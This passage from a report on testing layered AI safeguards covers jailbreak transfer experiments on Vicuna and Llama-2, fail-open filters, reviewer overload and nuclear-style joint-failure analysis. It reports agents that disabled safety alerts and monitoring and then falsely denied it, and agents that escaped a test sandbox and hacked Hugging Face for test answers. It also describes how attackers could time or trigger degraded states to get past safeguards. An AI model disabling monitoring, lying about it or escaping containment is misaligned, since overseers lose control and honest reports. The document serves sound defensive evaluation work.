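The safeguards were not independent, since 0.62 is far from zero. But the overlap existed before anyone installed a safeguard, mostly because Vicuna answers some harmful requests more readily than others. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation. Without this adjustment, a deployer could mistake the difference between requests for a flaw that its layers share.

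The control needs several runs. On Llama-2, which refuses far more, the three comparisons between unprotected runs gave phi values of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, the researchers had only the 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. The third run lowered the average to 0.30, and that apparently clear result no longer held.

The guard model's pairs had phi values of only 0.01 to 0.11, but phi is misleadingly low for a safeguard that blocks almost everything. This type of test is therefore more informative about weak safeguards than strong ones, which is a problem for a regulator.

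#### The same inputs

The researchers then replayed the final prompts from every search against every safeguard. The table shows some of the results for Vicuna, as the percentage of 100 prompts that drew a harmful answer. The 100 include prompts whose original attack had failed.

| Prompts made against | Improbable-text filter | Priming prompt | Aggregator | Guard model | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
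| Improbable-text filter | 68 | 71 | 58 | 2 | 68 |
| Priming prompt | 73 | 79 | 64 | 1 | 73 |
| Aggregator | 74 | 61 | 60 | 1 | 74 |
| Guard model | 78 | 76 | 55 | 3 | 78 |
| No safeguard | 76 | 68 | 54 | 1 | 76 |

Attacks seem to transfer almost everywhere except to the guard model, partly because the filter blocked none of these prompts. Its column is therefore identical to the one for no safeguard, and an attack that "transfers" to it has only reached an unprotected model. Four of the seven safeguards changed little or nothing on Vicuna, so the attacker had nothing specific to learn about them. Across the full table, the safeguard the prompts faced accounted for 97.7% of the variation, and the safeguard they were designed to beat accounted for 0.7%.

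#### A second class of attack

Against the automated search on Vicuna, the guard model was the only safeguard that looked worth keeping, cutting the attack's success from 74% to 3%. A different attacker, a language model that rewrites its own prompts, got 19% of its attacks past the guard. It tried about 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the automated search, so more attempts cannot explain its better result.

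The guard reduced the second attacker's success rate by about three percentage points, compared with 71 points for the automated search. Alotaibi and Ahmed note in the guard's defence that it still stopped 81% of the second attacker's attempts, but that attacker succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard. A deployer that had tested only one class of attack would have missed this difference.

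### The assembled stack compared with its parts

A deployer that has attacked each layer separately can estimate how many requests would get through the whole stack by counting those that succeeded against every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with direct attacks on the whole stack. The table shows the success rates on Vicuna under the automated search.

| Stack | Estimate from separate attacks | Measured on the assembled stack | Strongest safeguard alone |
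|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| The two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| The two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |

So few attacks succeeded with the guard model included that the comparison is almost uninformative. Without it, the six remaining safeguards together let through a share of attacks ten percentage points higher than the estimate. The combination improved on the best of the six by about seven points, less than half the estimated improvement. None of the four pairs the researchers tested did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama-2, the six safeguards together let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with an estimated 1.3% for the combination and 5.3% for the best safeguard alone.

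Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to safeguards that interact once assembled. For attacks, luck in the search probably explains much of it. The two text filters blocked almost none of the fluent prompts, so they had little opportunity to interact, yet the estimate for the pair was still seven points too low. The estimate counts a request only if both separate searches succeed, and each search sometimes fails by chance. This would lower the estimate even with no safeguards. For example, two runs that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a phi of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%. Whatever the cause, combining separate attack results made the stack look safer than it was.

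The safeguards clearly did interact to produce false refusals, where no search was involved. The assembled stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts. In the separate tests, at least one safeguard had refused 60 of these, and none had refused the other 23. The priming prompt and the aggregator both change how the model produces its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. On another 400 harmless prompts, the separate results predicted that the stack would refuse 90%, but it refused 99.5% (398).

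The guard model alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of the first set of harmless prompts. Adding six more safeguards did not detectably reduce successful attacks, but it more than tripled the refusals of those prompts, so no retailer could run the full stack.

### The objection from an intelligent adversary

Some critics doubt that correlation is worth measuring when the threat is an intelligent adversary. Two layers may never fail together by accident, but an adversary can look for an input that defeats both. On this view, methods borrowed from power stations and aircraft are misleading because they deal with parts that wear out, not with deliberate attacks.

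The researchers who measure correlation accept much of this. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the analogy with redundant machinery fails because an attacker chooses which cases the safeguards face and can change those cases after seeing what the safeguards share. Yang tested without an attacker and lists an adaptive attacker among the things still to be measured.

*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) makes the objection more precise with a model of networks that run different versions of the same software so that one flaw does not expose every machine. In the model, correlated flaws reduced the effort an attacker needed, but they made no difference against an attacker who could already exploit any flaw. Correlation therefore matters to the extent that attackers have limited time, money or skill, as most fraudsters do.

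The best reply is to attack the assembled stack, since that measures what an adversary achieves and requires no assumption about whether the layers fail independently. If a skilled team with full knowledge of the retailer's layers gets 40 of 100 fraudulent refunds paid, that result holds however correlated the layers' failures were. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that developers collect such evidence, involve third parties and repeat the assessment regularly. But it accepts attacks on either the combined safeguards or individual components, and results from components alone would leave the most important of the three questions unanswered.

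Testers can also report how much effort an attack took, which is more informative than a pass or fail when every system eventually fails. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK institute's researchers jailbroke every frontier system they tested, but the time needed rose for some models from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A retailer could compare a figure like that with what a successful fraud would earn.

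A test of the assembled stack still measures its resistance only to the adversary who took part. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences for image classifiers whose developers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. They concluded that such attacks must be carefully tailored to each defence and cannot be automated.

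An earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study shows that a weak search can make safeguards look stronger than they are. Results from testing each safeguard separately predicted that 19% of attacks would get past all six safeguards on Vicuna, but the direct attack on the full stack got none through because the search never found a prompt that all six accepted. In the revised experiment, the direct attack succeeded 57% of the time. A failed attack shows only that this attacker, with this budget, did not find a weakness. The deployer therefore has to report the success rate together with the classes of attack, the effort spent and what the attackers knew.

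Transfer tests remain useful alongside direct attacks because many attackers copy a trick that worked elsewhere and try it on many companies, rather than design one for a particular stack. A transfer table shows which layers such a trick would beat. It can also show the retailer which layer to replace after a direct attack succeeds. The retailer's layers will also miss some harmful actions that no one disguised, such as an agent's mistaken command to delete customer records. Ordinary correlation measurements are the right evidence for those cases.

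## Degraded conditions and cascading failures

Testers usually attack a stack while every layer is switched on, fully staffed and running the intended model. Real deployments spend part of their time in degraded conditions, where layers work worse than normal because of problems such as an outage, an overload, unfamiliar inputs or a substituted model. In a cascading failure, the failure of one layer makes the next more likely to fail.

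Degraded conditions and cascading failures both differ from common-mode failure, which depends on something the layers share. A degraded condition can weaken several layers at once even if they share no component, and it may affect each one differently. During a Christmas rush, the retailer's LLM judge may run out of time on some refunds while its reviewers hurry through others. In a cascade, a problem in one layer causes a problem in the next. For example, if the judge starts sending too many refunds for review, the reviewers may fall behind and miss frauds they would have caught on a quiet day.

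### Correlation that appears only under stress

Suppose two layers each miss 2% of frauds in normal conditions and 50% in a degraded state that occurs 5% of the time. Assume also that frauds arrive at a steady rate and that the layers fail independently within each state.

| State | Share of frauds | Each layer's miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Degraded | 5% | 50% | 25% |
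| Overall | 100% | 4.4% | 1.29% |

Multiplying the average miss rates gives an expected joint rate of 0.19%. The true rate is nearly seven times as high, and 97% of the joint misses occur in the degraded state. Phi is 0.26 over the whole period, but a test run entirely in normal conditions or entirely in the degraded state would show no correlation, because the correlation comes from both layers getting worse at the same time. The mathematics is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficult cases, except that here difficulty varies over time instead of from case to case.

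A deployer therefore has to measure the joint miss rate in each state and weight the results:

joint miss rate = sum over all states of (share of frauds arriving in that state × joint miss rate in that state)

Ordinary records contain few cases from rare states. In this example, a random sample of 200 past frauds would include only about ten from the degraded state. If the deployer creates that state deliberately, it can run as many test cases as it needs and use its operating records only to estimate the state's weight.

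Attackers can change that weight. If fraudsters notice when the system is degraded and send 20% of their frauds during those hours, the joint miss rate rises to about 5%. A fraudster who always waits for the degraded state, or who can cause it, gets past both layers 25% of the time. The deployer should therefore report the joint miss rate for each state as well as the weighted average.

### Failing open and failing closed

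Sometimes a layer returns no verdict, and the surrounding software determines what happens to the case. The layer fails open if the case goes through and closed if the stack stops it. Bloomfield and Rushby draw a related distinction between safe and unsafe failures, with a faulty train that comes to a halt as their example of a safe one. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, recommends testing how agents fail as well as whether they complete their tasks. For example, if a tool call is unsafe or the audit evidence is incomplete, the system should fail closed, or escalate, quarantine or narrow the action.

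Some widely available filters fail open by design. If the content filter for Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response carries the usual success code, and the only sign of the problem is an error message inside the filter's results, which developers have to look for.

Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes similar behaviour in Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses. If Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, Google's platform fails open and processes the request without screening it. But if a request is sent to a region that lacks the specified screening template, the integration fails closed and the request is not processed. A deployer therefore has to record the behaviour for each fault.

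How a filter fails also depends on the software around it, so a deployer cannot tell what will happen just from knowing which filter it has bought. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to AI models, can use Model Armor too. By default it blocks a request if Model Armor returns an error while scanning an attachment, but it can be set to skip that attachment instead.

Failing closed also causes problems. Khazraie Zamanpour (2026) reported on a Microsoft forum, in *Your request contains invalid content filter policy. Please provide a valid policy*, that requests to all models had begun to fail on 31 March with an error about the filter policy. A retailer in that position could not process refunds, and its staff might be tempted to switch the filter off. Stopping a protective action is also unsafe. Delaying a refund usually does little harm, but delaying the freeze on a hijacked account gives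 the thief more time.

### A test matrix

The deployer can run the same set of known frauds and honest refunds through a copy of the stack under each condition in turn.

| Condition | How to create it | What to measure | Open or closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer off | Disable each layer in turn | Joint misses by the remaining layers; time until someone notices | Open if the stack skips the layer; closed if it requires a verdict |
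| Timeouts | Delay a layer's replies beyond its time limit | Share of cases with no verdict; frauds among them | Depends on the timeout rule, which may differ between layers |
| Unfamiliar field or language | Translate known frauds; add cases from a new line of business | Each layer's misses and false alarms; joint misses | Rules usually fail open because unmatched text passes; models still return a verdict, right or wrong |
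| Substituted or outdated model | Send the judge's requests to an older or smaller model | Change in joint misses and escalations; whether records name the model that answered | Neither, because verdicts keep arriving |
| Overloaded reviewers | Raise escalations above capacity; plant known frauds in the queue | Age of the queue; time per case; share of planted frauds caught | Open if unanswered cases go through; closed if they expire as refusals |

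Missing verdicts may be concentrated among dangerous cases. When Yang ran judges on risky shell scripts, a platform filter blocked all of one judge's responses in four batches, which covered 40 scripts. Yang excluded those scripts from the analysis, but a live system has to handle such cases. If it treats a missing verdict as approval, a fraudster could benefit from writing a message alarming enough that the judge's host blocks it.

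A layer may also return a verdict after losing part of its usual input. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on 87 dangerous actions, with and without a human-written description of each. The judge missed seven without the descriptions and none with them. The descriptions sometimes revealed the threat, and on a larger set of actions they made almost no difference. Still, the retailer should test what its judge does when an order history fails to load.

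Unfamiliar inputs can weaken a layer without causing a visible error, as happened to Yang's rule layer outside its own field. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives three reasons a system may encounter such inputs. Its training data may not cover all its operating conditions, the data may come from simulations that differ from reality, or cases that were rare in training may become common. The retailer could face all three if it trained its classifier on invented English frauds, expanded into Poland and then saw a surge in forged courier receipts.

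A deployer could add a detector that sends unfamiliar inputs to a person, but the National Academies point out that such detectors also make mistakes. A learned model represents only the features its training task required, so a new kind of case can look ordinary if it differs in other features. The test should therefore include kinds of fraud that the detector's developers have never seen.

Model substitutions are easy to overlook, as Yang found. The retailer can test its monitoring by swapping the judge without telling the staff who watch it, then recording how long they take to notice.

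Measures that save capacity can also change verdicts. A busy deployer might ask its judge to assess ten actions per request instead of one. When Yang compared the two methods on about 100 actions per judge, roughly one verdict in ten changed. Some might have changed even if Yang had repeated the same requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batching. Still, it suggests that a deployer should test the configuration it will use at peak load.

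Testing the conditions one at a time won't reveal every interaction between them. The five conditions in the table form ten pairs. The retailer should at least test the pairs that a single event could cause, such as timeouts and overloaded reviewers on its busiest day.

### Outages, misconfiguration and disabled monitoring

Incidents from 2025 and 2026 show that these conditions occur in practice, although the public record is too incomplete to show how often. On 27 February 2026, errors affected every version of Google's Gemini models for about two hours, according to a copy of Google's incident notice on Pingoru (2026). A deployer using two different Gemini models as judges could have lost both at once, even if the two rarely made the same mistakes in normal operation.

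If the retailer's agent had also used Gemini, it would probably have stopped along with its judges, which is inconvenient but safe. An agent hosted elsewhere would have kept proposing refunds while its judges were down. Separate hosting therefore makes it less likely that the agent and judges fail together, but the agent may run unchecked unless the system blocks its actions when the judges are down.

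Overload can disable a filter even when its host is healthy, because providers limit how many requests a customer may send. Google Cloud advises Model Armor customers to request a limit 20% to 30% above their expected peak. In its example, 500 users a minute generate 1,000 checks, one for each prompt and one for each response, so the customer should request a limit of 1,200 to 1,300. That margin would cover an ordinary rise in traffic, but an attacker who doubled peak traffic would exceed the limit.

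A filter can also run without protecting anything. Google's standard command for attaching Model Armor to all of a project's Gemini requests sets it to inspect only, so it records violations without blocking them. The integration also cannot screen PDF files, and many of the retailer's forged receipts would probably arrive in that format. If the data-protection filter gives errors or is skipped, Google Cloud tells customers to check that the filter has the necessary permissions and that its template is in the right region.

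Klymok (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, described a filter that was set to block but never triggered when the user tested every category of harmful content. One user's forum post is weak evidence about the product, but Klymok's method was sound. A deployer that sends known harmful inputs through the live configuration will detect a filter that is configured but not working.

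An agent may itself switch off a safeguard. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) describes two such cases, which OpenAI disclosed from its own operations in October 2026. In one, a researcher had told an agent not to send messages about a task, and the agent disabled automatic safety alerts, apparently because it treated them as messages. In the other, an agent removed the monitoring from a program while moving it to a new system, then wrongly denied doing so when researchers asked. Both tasks were routine coding work that gave no reason to disable monitoring.

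OpenAI traced part of the problem to an exemption that let evaluations of weaker models run without this monitoring. A stronger model could use the same bypass. The company has since told its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to terminate any workload that lacks a valid safety case, a document that would specify the monitoring required. The system would then fail closed when monitoring is missing. A deployer that tests its stack with one layer off should also find out who can turn that layer off, and whether the agent can.

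People also disable safeguards on purpose, which increases reliance on those that remain. Gold reports in *OpenAI is hardening AI testing and training in light of hacking incidents* that OpenAI had lowered its agents' internal safeguards for a cybersecurity test when the agents escaped the test environment through a previously unknown bug. The agents then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. Before lowering the internal safeguards, the testers would have needed to know whether the test environment could contain the agents on its own.

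### A cascade from judge to reviewers

On a normal day, the retailer's agent proposes 10,000 actions an hour. The judge escalates 2% of them, or 200 an hour, to reviewers who can handle 250. One evening the judge's host substitutes an older model that escalates 6%, or 600 an hour, so 350 an hour go unreviewed.

If a test counted escalations as catches, the judge might appear to have improved. The damage occurs at the next layer, and its form depends on what the stack does with unreviewed cases. Suppose 24 of the 600 escalated cases are fraudulent, and reviewers take cases in random order and recognise every fraud they see. They would catch 10 frauds and leave 14 in the queue, along with 336 honest refunds.

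| Fallback rule | Immediate result each hour |
|---|---|
| Allow unreviewed refunds | The retailer pays 14 frauds |
| Refuse them | The retailer turns away 336 honest customers |
| Hold them | The queue grows by 350 cases |
| Slow the agent until reviewers can keep up | The agent proposes fewer than 4,200 actions instead of 10,000 |

If the average fraud is worth £450, the first rule costs the retailer about £50,000 over an eight-hour night. 58% of the escalated frauds never reach a human reviewer, although the stack still appears to have one.

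Refusing the refunds prevents those losses but can prolong the overload. If half of the refused customers, honest and fraudulent, apply again an hour later and the judge escalates them all again, the number of unreviewed cases rises from 350 to 525 in the second hour and eventually approaches 700. The retailer can weaken this loop by asking customers to wait a day before they reapply.

Holding the refunds spreads the problem over several days. After eight hours the queue contains 2,800 cases, so a refund arriving at that point waits about 11 hours. Once the judge returns to normal, the reviewers can handle only 50 more cases an hour than they receive, so clearing the backlog takes another 56 hours.

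Reviewers may instead try to review all 600 cases, which leaves them about 42% of the usual time for each one. Unless they still catch more than 10 of the 24 frauds, this is no better than allowing the unreviewed refunds.

Trouble begins well before escalations exceed capacity. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for enforcing rules on agents while they run, applies a standard formula for queues:

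average wait = probability of having to wait / (c × μ − λ)

where c is the number of reviewers, μ is how many cases each handles in an hour, and λ is the number of escalations an hour. With ten reviewers who each handle 25 cases, 200 escalations give an average wait of about 30 seconds. At 240 escalations, just 2.4% of all actions, the wait is about five minutes. At 250 or more, the queue has no stable average and keeps growing. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of one another, so a coordinated burst of frauds would cause longer delays.

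Besanson compares the wait for a reviewer with the time in which an action can still be undone without mounting costs. If no reviewer can respond within that time, the framework requires the system to refuse the action. In one example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more is refused if no reviewer responds within ten minutes. Besanson objects to allowing actions by default because that would remove the human check whenever reviewers are overloaded, and an attacker could overload them deliberately.

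Other proposals are meant to keep the queue from reaching that point. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer. Above that limit, the deployer would have to slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes narrowing what the agent may do, or requiring a second approver, when escalations surge. Narrowing the agent's powers is the better response to an overload. For the retailer, a second approver would add to the reviewers' workload, because 600 escalations would then need up to 1,200 reviews.

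Hiring more reviewers may not be enough if the increase in review load is lasting. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that hiring raises review capacity at best in proportion to the number of staff, while the load can grow at a compound rate if anyone can submit work. This applies to the retailer, because fraudsters can use AI to generate claims, but not to an institution that controls its own caseload, such as a hospital whose doctors use AI to help with diagnoses.

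### How overload affects reviewers' accuracy

Reviewers' accuracy can fall as requests accumulate, as it did among Anthropic's testers. The cascade described so far omits this decline because it is based on the assumption that reviewers recognise every fraud they see.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, ran a simulation with 125 actions by coding agents. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan varied how many actions an automatic guard sent to the reviewer and measured the share of dangerous actions that got through.

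| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to a person was less safe than sending the riskiest two-thirds or so. Turan acknowledges that this general pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the model leaves out recovery through rest. The percentages are therefore not estimates for real reviewers and are not a sound basis for a legal limit.

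An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let such an attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 filler actions. A guard that escalated 26% kept the success rate at zero until the attacker had sent about 100 filler actions. After roughly 250, both guards were equally vulnerable.

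Turan limits the analysis to subjective decisions and excludes areas such as bank fraud, where the truth eventually comes out and a deployer can measure which checker is more accurate. Many refund frauds belong to the excluded group, so the retailer can test its own reviewers instead of relying on an assumed fatigue curve.

False alarms cause much of the load because most actions are harmless. If the judge wrongly escalates 3% of 10,000 honest refunds, those 300 cases alone exceed the reviewers' capacity of 250. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point and argues that reviewers give each case less attention when they have to review everything. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which sending people only selected cases detected about 15% more harmful behaviour than sending them everything, at the same false alarm rate of 1%.

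*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends measuring reviewers under load by planting known bad cases in the approval queue and recording how many they catch. It also recommends that deployers track the age of the queue, the time spent on each case and how often reviewers overrule the system. A precise estimate of the catch rate requires many planted cases. If reviewers catch 18 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

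The test should also vary what reviewers see, since people tend to adopt a machine's conclusion. The retailer could hide the judge's verdict for half of the planted frauds and show a mistaken approval for the rest, at both normal and peak load. If reviewers catch fewer frauds when they see the mistaken approval, the judge's errors are influencing them. If this difference is larger at peak load, overload is making the cascade worse.

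### Working forwards from a fault and backwards from a disaster

A deployer cannot test every combination of conditions, so it needs a way to choose scenarios. Banks' stress tests involve a similar choice. Engineers use two complementary approaches. One follows a fault to its effects, and the other starts with a disaster and looks for its causes.

Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from each component. The analyst lists the ways the component can fail and traces what would happen next. For the retailer's judge, the list would include no verdict, a late verdict, a wrong approval and too many escalations. Too many escalations would fill the queue and then trigger the fallback rule.

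A diagram of dependencies can make the tracing more precise. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, model the software of a self-driving car as a network of functions in which a fault can spread along each link with a given probability. If two faulty functions feed a third with probabilities f₁ and f₂, the third becomes faulty with probability

f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

Suppose a truncated attachment misleads the retailer's reviewer 30% of the time and a wrong verdict from the judge does so 50% of the time. If both faults occur and act independently, they mislead the reviewer 65% of the time.

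Bansal and colleagues also classify functions by their position relative to the one being checked. The tool that extracts attachments is upstream of the retailer's judge, so its faults can affect the judge. The reviewer is downstream and can be affected by the judge's errors. A rule that checks only the refund amount is neither upstream nor downstream of the judge. A safeguard that uses information from the system it checks may create a new path for faults, so the paper sets formal conditions for doing this.

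The model assumes that the stack has no loops, but the retailer's stack has one, because customers who reapply after a refusal send the effects of the reviewers' overload back to the judge. The analyst therefore has to trace the cascade over several hours, as in the example where the number of unreviewed cases climbed towards 700.

Fault tree analysis works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The retailer might start with a loss of £50,000 in fraudulent refunds overnight. For that to happen, the rule filter, the classifier, the judge and the reviewers must all have failed to stop the refunds. The reviewers either approved them or never saw them. If they never saw them, the queue must have been too long and the fallback rule must have allowed unreviewed refunds. The queue could have grown because the judge degraded, an attacker flooded the queue or too few people were on shift.

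In this analysis, the fallback rule matters whatever made the queue too long, so it may be the easiest thing to change. The same cause can also appear on several branches. If the classifier and the judge use the same host, a single outage could make the classifier fail open and the judge fall back to an older model. Multiplying the probabilities of those two failures would then understate the risk, just as multiplying miss rates does.

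Both methods can miss failures in which every component works as designed. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between working components, and that analysts miss them by drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. In the retailer's cascade, the retailer loses money even though each part follows its specification: the judge escalates uncertain cases, the queue releases old ones and the payment system pays whatever it receives.

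System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, addresses this problem. The analyst identifies the losses to avoid, maps who or what controls each action, and then asks when giving an instruction, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time could cause a loss. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that applied the method to a prescription-drug monitoring system and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

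### Scenarios that nobody imagined

Critics of scenario testing object that it covers only the failures its designers thought of, and OpenAI's experience supports them. When the company gave some staff access to a model that could work for long periods, they encountered failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions and then restored limited access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can predict all of a model's behaviour.

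Testing effects instead of causes answers part of the objection. The retailer can disconnect its judge and see what happens without imagining every reason the judge might stop responding. The result will apply to a power cut, an expired password or a fault that no one has thought of. The retailer can test a sudden tripling of escalations in the same way. This approach fails when an unforeseen event changes several layers in a combination the deployer never tried, or causes a layer to make new kinds of errors while it keeps running.

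Random fault injection can uncover some of those combinations. The deployer runs a program that randomly delays, disconnects or replaces layers in a copy of the stack, and records any combination that lets known frauds through. Because the program draws on a list of faults that somebody wrote, this method is better at finding unexpected combinations than unexpected kinds of fault.

For the rest, a deployer has to notice failures early and limit the damage. Bloomfield and Rushby consider recovery a suitable strategy for new technologies when some failures are acceptable, but not when the harm would be irreversible. The retailer may be able to recover a mistaken refund, but not a customer database that the agent deletes when there is no backup. The stack should therefore refuse deletions whenever any of its layers is missing or overloaded.

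## How nuclear, aviation and financial regulators handle joint failure

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and banks have long dealt with safeguards that fail together. US nuclear regulators tell applicants to assume that a shared defect disables a safety system and to show that the plant would cope. European aviation regulators let manufacturers multiply failure probabilities only after checking that the failures are independent. Financial supervisors test many banks against the same hypothetical crisis at once.

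### Nuclear power: assuming the shared defect

A nuclear plant has several copies of its most important safety equipment, so that one can fail without causing an accident. If all the copies run the same software, one undiscovered error could disable them all at once. In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for this kind of failure.

Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets out its approach to digital control systems in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), now in its ninth revision. The document guides NRC reviewers. Applicants may use a different method but must explain how it satisfies the regulations. The NRC starts from the premise that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely joint failures are, although engineers can still work out what would happen if one occurred.

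The applicant first classifies the system by its importance to safety. A reactor shutdown system needs a detailed analysis, while a control room chiller needs a less rigorous one because staff could control the temperature in other ways or shut down the plant. If a minor system is connected to a major one, the applicant has to analyse both with the same care.

The applicant then assumes that a hidden defect affects every part of the system that contains it, so all functions that use the same block of software fail together. The defect may stop the system from acting when it should, or make it act when it shouldn't. The applicant combines a failure to act with each event in the plant's accident analysis, such as a loss of outside power, one at a time, and treats an unwanted action as the start of a separate event. The NRC warns that a partial response can be worse than none. If only part of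 the emergency cooling starts but the displays show success, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if nothing had started.

#### Ruling a failure out

The applicant can exclude a failure from the analysis by showing that the design prevents it, for example by using different parts that can each perform the safety function alone. These parts must not share power supplies, memory, communications modules or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. The NRC mentions a method for scoring diversity numerically, but warns against relying on the score alone because nobody has benchmarked the method.

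Another way is testing, but the applicant has to test every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every transition between modes. The tested system must accurately represent the one the plant will install. A simple device might pass, but a language model has too many possible inputs to test. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of just 20 words, so no deployer could rule out a shared defect in two LLM judges this way.

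Applicants can propose other techniques. The NRC's example is a watchdog timer that puts equipment into a safe state and does not depend on the software it monitors. For less important systems, a qualitative argument about design, development and operating experience may be enough.

#### When a backup is needed

For any failure that remains, the applicant can rely on a diverse backup, one that the same defect is unlikely to disable. The backup may do the same job or a different one, and may be automatic or manual. Existing equipment qualifies if it is reliable enough. Manual action qualifies if a human-factors evaluation shows that operators can perform it reliably in the time available. The operators' controls also have to connect downstream of the equipment that might fail, so the failure cannot block them.

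By that standard, the retailer could not count its human reviewers as a backup without testing them, especially if they read a summary written by the agent they are supposed to check.

The applicant must provide a diverse backup if a shared failure would add significantly to the plant's risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate. The control room also needs independent displays and manual controls for the most critical functions, such as controlling the nuclear reaction and removing heat, unless the applicant proposes something equally safe.

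#### What result is acceptable

An applicant without a backup can try to show that the consequences would be tolerable. For events expected during a plant's lifetime, the radiation released must not exceed 10% of the NRC's dose guidelines, and the reactor's cooling circuit must stay intact. For rarer accidents, the release must stay within the full guidelines, and the cooling circuit and containment building must stay intact. The applicant may use realistic assumptions about the plant's condition instead of the pessimistic ones that ordinary accident analysis requires.

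In the other route, the applicant calculates how much the shared failure would raise the plant's risk, setting the failure's probability to 1 or justifying a lower but still cautious value. If the failure adds less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage and less than one in ten million per year to the frequency of a large early release of radiation, it is not significant, and normal design and verification are enough.

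In a simplified case with one type of event,

added core damage frequency = events per year that need the system × probability that the remaining defences fail

Suppose such an event occurs once in 100 years and the remaining defences fail once in 20,000 demands. The added frequency is 0.01 × 0.00005, or 0.5 in a million per year, which is below the limit. If those defences fail once in 1,000 demands, the added frequency is 10 in a million per year, ten times the limit. The method still depends on estimates, but only of events and equipment that engineers usually understand better than hidden software defects.

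#### Industry's objections

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, was the only organisation to comment on the draft. According to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the institute's most important objection was to the assumption that the shared failure is certain. The institute argued that adding this assumption to already cautious fire models could distort the results. It wanted applicants to be able to use justified best estimates.

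NRC staff refused because experience with digital systems was too limited to support such estimates. They pointed out that reviewers could accept a cautious value below 1, and said they might consider best estimates if better data became available.

The institute also wanted the position to cover only the most important safety systems. The staff replied that the Commission's policy applied to digital control systems generally, but kept the lighter treatment for minor ones. When the institute asked to limit the analysis to operator actions meant to compensate for the failure, the staff insisted on including every operator action the failure affects. The AI equivalent would be to check whether a failed judge also misleads the reviewers.

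The staff conceded some points. The draft had called for independent confirmation that an applicant's hazard analysis was "correct and complete". The institute objected that this went beyond reasonable assurance, and the final text requires only a demonstration that the analysis is "sufficiently correct and complete". The staff also added the watchdog timer at the institute's suggestion.

The institute's concern about distorted results is reasonable, since several cautious assumptions together can make a small risk look large. But the staff's answer is stronger, because without data, a best estimate would mostly reflect the judgement of the company that benefits from a low number.

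### Reporting joint failures

US nuclear plants must also report certain joint failures even when no accident follows. The rule, 10 CFR 50.73(a)(2)(vii) (*Licensee event report system*, eCFR), applies when a single cause disables two independent trains or channels in one safety system, or at least one in each of several systems. A train is a set of equipment that can do the system's job, and a channel is a set of sensors and logic that helps to trigger it. The rule covers systems that shut down the reactor, remove leftover heat, control radioactive releases or limit the effects of an accident.

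A separate provision on lost safety functions treats single failures more leniently. The plant need not report the failure of one component if other equipment in the same system was available to do the job. For the retailer, the equivalent of a reportable event would be a broken attachment tool that left both its classifier and its judge unable to read attachments, even if no fraudster exploited the fault.

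The plant must submit a written report within 60 days of discovering an event, and the rule covers events that occurred up to three years before discovery. The report must give the cause and mechanism of each failure if known, how staff discovered it, which other systems could have done the same job, any similar events at the plant and what the plant will do to prevent a recurrence. It must also name the manufacturer and model of each failed component, so the NRC can look for the same fault elsewhere.

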